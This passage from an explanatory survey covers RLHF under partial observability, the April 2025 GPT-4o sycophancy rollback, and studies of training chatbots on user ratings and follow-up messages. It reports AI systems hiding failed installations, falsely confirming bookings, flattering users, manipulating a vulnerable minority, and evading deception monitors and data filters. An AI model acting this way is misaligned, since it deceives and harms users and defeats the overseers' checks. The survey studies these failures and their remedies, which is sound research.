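There is no ambiguity if the rater sees everything, and there can be none even when she doesn't, as in the example with the detailed log. Only two sessions in that task look alike to her, stopping after the first package and installing the second with the ordinary log. Ratings of the other sessions determine the rewards of the states involved in stopping, and therefore the return from stopping. The return from installing the second package with the ordinary log then follows by subtraction from the rater's estimate for the log that both sessions produce.

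Noise alone doesn't necessarily create ambiguity either. If the rater reasons correctly about a randomly distorted version of events that still carries all the information on average, unlimited comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

### A test with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on the two installation tasks. They calculated a simulated rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sessions, fitted a reward to those probabilities, and computed the best policy for that reward. One learner assumed the rater had seen everything, while the other was given her exact beliefs.

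| Task and rater | Standard RLHF | With the rater's beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hide failures | Hide failures | Try openly |
| Hidden failures, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Try openly | Stop | Stop |
| Detailed log, rater 90% sure that silence means success | Stop | Install with ordinary log | Install with ordinary log |
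| Detailed log, rater 10% sure that silence means success | Install with detailed log | Install with ordinary log | Install with ordinary log |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and knowing the rater's beliefs fixed three of them. The theory guarantees success only in the two cases with the detailed log, where the ambiguity is empty. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The test was also easy, because the learner received exact choice probabilities and the exact beliefs that had produced them.

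### How realistic is the rater?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose according to their formula, but they call the formula an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. This is a reasonable defence of the warning, but it supports the remedy less well, because the remedy needs a correct model of how people choose as well as what they believe.

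The assumption about beliefs is also unrealistic. Nobody who skims a log of thousands of lines assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events, and different raters will interpret the same log differently. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The system may also have to estimate hidden facts about the user, such as her goals. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes how errors in those estimates affect the learned reward.

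The analysis also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the computer, but a conversational assistant can tell her that the installation worked. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a broader model in which the person and the assistant each see part of the situation, and the assistant's actions can directly affect what the person sees.

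Evidence from real raters is mixed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's whole answer to a question about a long text, but gave them only three minutes to check it. Raters approved 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF with a general reward model and 70.2% afterward, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

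But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original study's code, which they argue made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original study is therefore weak support for the theory, though the critique doesn't refute the theory's mathematics.

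Automatic judges have the same problem as human raters when they see only part of what the system did. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), judges scored 2,849 actions by how much progress each made towards the agent's goal. When a judge was shown each action's immediate result, the action's rank within its session changed by an average of 1.95 places. When the judge was shown the whole session, the average change was 3.30 places. In one household task, a judge that saw neither gave 0.79 to putting an object down too early and only 0.23 to going to the microwave, which deserved more credit once the rest of the session was visible. These shifts show that rankings depend on what the judge sees, but not that every new ranking was more accurate.

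### Rating after the outcome is known

One remedy is to show raters the outcome before they judge the conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models that advised shoppers. Standard training used ratings given straight after the conversation. In their version, raters first saw a second model's simulation of what the shopper bought and how it turned out. The simulation can predict the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing from false promises.

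A larger language model played the shoppers and raters during training. The researchers then tested the resulting chatbots with 200 people, who each had a requirement such as an 8K television. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the maximum given for the lowest available price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
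|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Compared with the reading test, this is more direct evidence that people fill gaps in their knowledge with what a system tells them.

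Participants could ask only a few fixed questions, and the replies they read were generated in advance. The shop also had a record of every product's features, which made the outcome easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many steps. The consequences of career advice would be much harder to simulate than those of buying a television.

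### Modelling what raters notice

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the original remedy less demanding. They model the rater's beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw, instead of her beliefs about whole sessions. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the rater values it. Her rating uses the same values but replaces the actual strengths with those she believes are present.

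Suppose a rater looks at several pieces of code and misses the only security flaw. Her ratings then don't show how much she dislikes such flaws, and a reward that favours them fits her feedback perfectly. Adding an example with a flaw she does notice can solve this. If she gives −2 to that code and 1 to the code with the missed flaw, and she sees no other difference between them, a flaw must be worth −3 to her. The learner can then correct her rating of the code with the missed flaw from 1 to −2.

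More generally, feedback determines the true return if every session's real features are a weighted combination of the features the rater believed she saw across the examples. She can therefore misread some examples as long as her feedback on others reveals her values. But when she misses a flaw, the learner must know that the flaw is there and that she missed it, and learning this may be as hard as the original problem.

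Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to list a rater's features exactly. They prove that a richer model will also work if it can represent every return function and set of ratings that the rater's real model could, and if it leaves no ambiguity. Meeting the first condition can make the second harder to meet, because a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the real one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large language models but did not test this.

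### Giving the full record to a monitor

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks. They criticize Lang and colleagues' method on these grounds, along with a 2025 method by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues for reducing deception in language-model dialogue. They instead give the missing information to another model.

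This model, called the monitor, reads the full record of what the system did and reports any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks each report against the record. The system's reward becomes

R_obs − λV

where R_obs is the reward for the visible outcome, V is the verifier's score for a confirmed report, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor keeps learning alongside the system. When the researchers used a fixed monitor, deception sometimes fell at first and then returned, because the system found wording that got past it.

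Li and colleagues tested the method on small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three kinds of task. In one, the models answered questions with access to a forbidden source of correct answers. They used the source almost every time after ordinary reinforcement learning, but almost never with the trained monitor. With the monitor, they also answered more questions correctly without using the source than they had before training. A weaker monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well on the largest model.

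The method depends on how well the verifier catches false reports. In one test, when the verifier no longer checked that quoted evidence appeared in the record, it accepted about half of all false reports, and the models went back to using the forbidden source. The monitor also needs access to everything relevant. A log of actions can show that an assistant hid a failed installation, but it may not show whether the user wanted the package.

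## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up ratings as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give this example in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. More seriously, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

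### A new reward among several

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once. When choosing them, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including changes to the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

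The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

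A simple example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.20 points below a frank one. Adding the thumbs signal raises the flattering answer by 0.12 points relative to the frank one, and another training change does the same. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.08 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

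### How much was due to the thumbs?

In that example, no definite share of the fault can be attributed to the thumbs signal, because removing either change would have prevented the fault. To find out what happened in the real update, OpenAI would have to train the model with and without the thumbs signal and compare the results. It has published no such comparison. Its accounts also leave out what the primary signal was, how much weight each signal had, how many ratings it used and how it converted them into rewards.

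The two accounts OpenAI published that week do not quite agree on whether the signal was new. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, and says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The second says the update introduced an additional reward signal based on these ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in training in some other way, but neither account explains this.

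In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes a newsletter about training language models, gives a likely account of what happened. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that this reward model was too easy to exploit. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. That is too strong, since the weight given to each reward also matters, but flattery is easier to learn than better answers to hard questions.

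Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI reached the firmer conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. However, their article also gives evidence that ratings were not the only cause. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it could not have caused the sycophancy in the March version.

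The worst cases the reporters found involved nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These conversations took place over many months, so a version that was live for a few days cannot account for all of them either.

### Why the tests passed

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. These tests compare versions by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

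Because the A/B test relied on the same kind of approval as the thumbs signal, it could not expose a fault in that signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts ratings records the added flattery as an improvement. The same problem arose when Feng and colleagues used one automatic score for both training and evaluation.

The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec includes an instruction for models to avoid it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

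The only warnings came from OpenAI's staff. Experienced employees talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly report sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But the newspaper's sources say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy.

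In either case, OpenAI had to choose between trusting favourable measurements and trusting an impression that nobody could quantify. It released the model because test users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert thinks the mistake was natural, because researchers are used to improving measurable scores and can easily assume that hundreds of measurements cover everything.

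It is less clear why users complained so quickly about a model that test users had preferred. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority. Or people may enjoy flattery in one answer but tire of it over several days, which would fit OpenAI's account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

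### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception or other behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an opt-in early trial for users, and fuller announcements of small updates. These changes should make a sycophantic model easier to catch, but none commits OpenAI to removing thumbs ratings from the reward.

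OpenAI has said little about the reward itself. In its first account, the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how, and that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

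OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more specific remedy. OpenAI scored answers from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o that month, for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In the card, OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method for these measurements as for the reward. If it did, the measurements would miss any flattery that the method fails to detect.

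OpenAI still uses user feedback to train part of the system. GPT-5 includes a router that decides whether a faster or slower model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, how often they prefer an answer, and measured correctness, which does not depend on users' approval. OpenAI later added tests of how its models respond to emotional reliance and to signs of delusion or mania.

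Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5, the less flattering model, colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company that removes user approval from the reward can therefore still return to optimizing for it through its business targets.

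### Training on simulated thumbs

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the April update, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested the same mechanism in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used thumbs ratings from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the assistant to make answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, then repeated the process with the new version. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers rated good or bad and does not need pairs of answers to the same prompt. This suits thumbs ratings because a user normally sees and rates only one answer.

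| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a first harmful act, such as smoking | Advice that led them to try it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | Play down the risks |
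| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant behaved well at first in most settings, though it gave some bad advice and agreed a fair amount with users' political views. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

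The booking result is the closest to the dialogue systems in earlier sections. The booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see, so a false confirmation earned a thumbs-up. Lang and colleagues' theory of raters with a partial view predicts this kind of failure.

### When only 2% of users can be swayed

The therapy result seems to depend on the unrealistic assumption that every user rewards encouragement to do something harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into a majority who gave a thumbs-up to sound advice and a minority who rewarded such encouragement. The background text for this minority usually implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

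Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did not need to be told that these users were gullible, because other differences in their background text were enough.

The majority's ratings do not protect a small minority here, because the assistant can treat the two groups differently. Encouraging the 2% raises the average reward without lowering anyone else's ratings. The behaviour is also hard to detect, because only about 20 conversations in a random sample of 1,000 would involve the minority, and a tester who does not resemble them would never see it.

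Two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often showed little or no change after training, even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of the users did, the assistant scored the same as before training. OpenAI left an obvious gap by not testing for sycophancy, but these results suggest that a general test might not have been enough.

The experiment shows that training can find such users if they exist and can be recognised from what they write, but not how many real people would reward harmful advice or how clearly their messages would identify them. Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment with real users, partly for ethical reasons. They acknowledge that the advice setting is especially artificial because its simulated users have a good experience whenever they do the harmful thing.

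### Filtering out bad conversations

Williams and colleagues expected cleaning the training data to prevent most of the harm. They used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the assistant's behaviour looked harmful, whatever rating the user had given. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples.

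Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant instead learned to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour passed the filter, and a user would find it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

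Filtering failed for different reasons in different tasks. In booking and advice, the filter missed much of the subtler manipulation. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the assistant still became harmful because it learned from borderline answers that the filter let through, and then went further than they did.

The researchers also tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

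Letting the assistant reason in writing before it answered did not help either. The researchers found that this reasoning nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* provides evidence from real users. Researchers at Meta trained a chatbot for helpfulness, safety and "love" reactions, which are hearts that people can add to its messages, and varied how much the reactions counted.

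They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return. Hearts are also rare, at about one per 1,000 messages, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the versions and gave each version at least a million prompts.

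| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages (approximate) | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise with the larger weight was very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise with the smaller weight was less certain (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%). The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies did not get longer.

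Meta's researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If these are standard reward model scores, the gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original model's answer to the most heavily trained model's about 56% of the time. This small but real loss came with a gain of roughly 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

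The models also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, presumably because people gave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations. The reward model could not distinguish this correlation from causation. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

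The goodbyes were easy to spot because they made no sense in context. The reward model also had less visible faults. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

### Why people rate agreement highly

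Hearts reward a pleasant tone, but the April update raises the more specific question of whether people give better ratings to a model that tells them they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer had behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

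The Decoder reprints one of them, from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave each participant a chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that did not.

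Participants rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher.

If the frank answer was the better advice, the half-point difference is a systematic error that collecting more ratings would not remove, though it may seem small compared with the differences between individual users' ratings. A reward model would learn the preference for agreement, and training could then push the chatbot to agree with users far more than the rated answers did.

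The result also casts doubt on using return visits to correct for the flaws in thumbs ratings, since people said they would rather return to the chatbot that agreed with them. However, this was their intention after a single conversation, and the experiments did not follow them over the next few weeks, when they might have tired of the agreement or regretted the advice.

The study has two other limits. Its chatbots either endorsed or disapproved of the user, with no neutral version, so the ratings do not show whether people were rewarding agreement or punishing criticism. The study shows that a developer who trains on such ratings will be rewarding sycophancy, but it does not show that user ratings made the 11 models sycophantic, because it did not vary how they were trained.

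Part of the problem may be that users rate the answers to their own questions. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that this leads to sycophancy. A rater who didn't ask the question has less reason to want a flattering answer. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it cannot adapt its manipulation to that person's weaknesses.

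### The case for keeping users' ratings

Replacing users with paid raters would again base the ratings on guidelines that developers write, which Meta's researchers argue may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Paid raters would also have to guess what a user wanted from a conversation about a holiday or a family quarrel. Users' reactions can also reveal failures that the developers never thought to test for, as the complaints about GPT-4o did.

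Ratings can also be accurate measurements. Meta's reward model predicted how the rate of hearts would change across ten earlier versions of its chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the live results. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts. Once a model has learned to attract hearts, a higher rate no longer means that it has improved in other ways. Training on ratings therefore makes them much less useful as an independent check.

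If ratings are part of the reward, giving them a small weight limits the damage. With Meta's smaller weight, hearts rose about a third as much as with the larger one, and helpfulness fell a little over a quarter as much. The chatbot did not say goodbye over and over, but it still asked far fewer follow-up questions.

Developers also have to apply the other rewards to the same answers. Meta used separate sets of prompts to train for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so when the chatbot earned a reward for a warm but pointless goodbye, the helpfulness reward did not apply to that answer. The researchers suggest counting the heart prediction only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness, though they did not test this. OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 could help in a similar way if it applies to the answers that users' ratings would favour.

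Even this might not protect a small group of at-risk users if the other rewards don't reflect the risk to them. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers from the training conversations, because general tests may include no similar users. Developers can also measure behaviour, such as whether people keep an assistant's work, which depends less on how an answer makes them feel.

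## Chat logs: reading a user's verdict from the next message

Most chatbot users never rate an answer, but many send another message. They may rephrase the request, correct the answer or say thank you. Alexa's query rewriter learned from similar rephrasings of short commands. Follow-up messages to a chatbot are harder to interpret because they can also be new requests or natural next steps.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare language models, so more of its requests are meant to test the models.

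### Five kinds of reaction

The researchers used five categories from earlier work by Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend. All except praise count as negative.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great job!" |
| Rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments" |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's not right" |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" |
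| Asking for something the answer left out | "How long does that take?" |

They labelled every follow-up message in 108 conversations by hand. By their counts, the user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones. From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback. Negative feedback was common in later messages, and praise was rare.

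These figures probably overstate how often users were dissatisfied, since someone who asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot may be happy with the rest of it. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how many follow-up messages contained feedback. The counts above imply 83%, while one test of an automatic detector implies 67% and another about 25%.

The detector was GPT-4o-mini, prompted with written instructions and a few examples. In whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. When it also had to separate praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it called negative were negative. Two of the researchers agreed much better with each other (κ = 0.74), so the categories themselves are usable.

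However, even a careful reader has to guess how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such an answer. Several programs ranked the messages by how likely they were to follow one. A random ranking would have an average precision of 17.8%. GPT-5.1 reached 25.9% when it read only the user's message, and the best program reached 33.2%.

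One small trained model scored almost as high when given only the chatbot's answer (32.0%) as when given only the user's reply (33.1%). The trained models' scores may also be too high, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data. Ultes found that such overlap had made an earlier estimator of interaction quality look better than it was.

### Reactions to something other than the answer

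A reaction can also depend on what the user was trying to do. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. They read some of these conversations and found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers were responses to attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A policy that learns from such praise would comply with these requests more often.

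Poorly written requests may also lead to complaints. In LMSYS, requests that drew negative feedback scored 0.23 on a measure of prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen requests. There was no such difference in WildChat.

Refusals explained little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common before complaints as before praise. But they can still mislead a reward model. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on WildChat, reports that some users complained after the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive question.

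### Rephrasing as a penalty in question answering

Rephrasing is clearer evidence of failure when a question has one correct answer. Kaiser (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Feedback for Conversational Question Answering*, describes CONQUER, a system that bases its reward on whether the user rephrases. CONQUER uses Wikidata, a large database of facts, to answer series of questions, such as when a film came out and who starred in it. It starts from database items related to the conversation, and its policy chooses which link to follow to an answer.

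CONQUER receives a reward of 1 if the user's next message is a new question and −1 if it rephrases the old one. Training makes CONQUER more likely to choose links that led to higher rewards.

To collect rewordings, Kaiser had 30 students use an early version of the system. When it gave a wrong answer, they were prompted to reword the question, up to four times. She then trained a detector that recognised 95% of rewordings, although 19% of the messages it flagged were new questions.

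CONQUER answered 33.9% of questions correctly within five attempts when detection was perfect and simulated users never moved on after a wrong answer. With the imperfect detector and users who moved on once they ran out of rewordings, it answered 33.5%. An earlier system, Convex, answered 22.5%. Some of CONQUER's lead comes from its design, because it also beat Convex, by 26.3% to 18.4%, when its reward came from known correct answers on a related dataset.

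The simulation checked each answer against the correct one, so these simulated users noticed every mistake and kept rewording the question until they ran out of alternatives. A real user who asks when a film came out may accept a wrong date if it seems plausible.

Kaiser acknowledges that users don't know the right answer in advance, but expects them to notice an answer of the wrong type, such as a person when they asked for a film. With such users, the reward would penalise a person's name but give full credit to the wrong film. The simulation did not test this systematic error.

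### Using the message or only its polarity

CONQUER uses the next message only to judge whether the previous answer was good or bad. But a user who writes "make it shorter" is also explaining what to change. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether this extra information helps when training a chatbot.

They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn negative feedback. In one version they gave it the original answer and the user's reaction, and in another only the request. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to random requests. In another comparison, they trained only on whether feedback was positive or negative, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the method Williams and colleagues applied to simulated thumbs ratings.

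They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 longer requests from real users, taken from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the results of training on WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
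| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, reaction not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, reaction used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the reaction gave the best MT-Bench scores for both models. On WildBench, using the reaction did worse than ignoring it, and Vicuna scored lower than before training. Training on LMSYS gave the same pattern, except that using the reaction did not improve Mistral's MT-Bench score.

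The last two rows isolate the effect of the feedback's content, since they differ only in whether GPT-4o-mini was given the user's reaction. The polarity row is not a fair test of polarity against content because those models were not trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers, and Mistral gained far more from imitating that stronger model than from any choice about feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that users in WildBench already explain clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows their requests less closely. The weak detector may also have contributed. If most of the messages it labelled as complaints were ordinary follow-ups, many of the new answers would have included things the user had not yet asked for.

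### A dispute about the judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the feedback was useful but the evaluation did not measure its usefulness. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they introduced errors into good answers and asked models to revise the altered answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account.

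The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed such errors on a sample of these tasks.

| What the feedback told the model | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 60% |
| What the problem is | 66% |
| How to fix it | 81% |

Polarity alone therefore helped, but content helped much more. With feedback from real conversations, Qwen3-8B fixed 53% of problems, compared with 26% without it.

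The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare revisions made with and without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's fixed answer in only 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. It seemed to favour stylistic improvements over substantive corrections.

The 34% figure is less reliable because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with a human annotator on real conversations (κ = 0.24). The check agreed well on planted errors (κ = 0.81), so the evidence of a biased judge is stronger there.

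It is unclear whether this explains the WildBench results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train models on them. The same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks, yet using the reaction raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. A biased judge could still produce this pattern if it judges hard questions less accurately. In support of this, Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer in 88% of cases where it could repair the error without help, and 72% where it could not.

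They also found that many corrections apply only to one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained on the corrected answer may start giving vegan recipes to everyone. Their filter classified only 48% of the feedback in real conversations as feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question.

### Learning from what the model would have said

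Training on the content of users' reactions usually requires a program to find those reactions first. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, separates new requests from repeat attempts at the same task, then trains on answers rewritten to account for the user's follow-up.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this sorting step. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model the original request together with this complaint, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer. For word i, the reward is

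Aᵢ = ln [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)]

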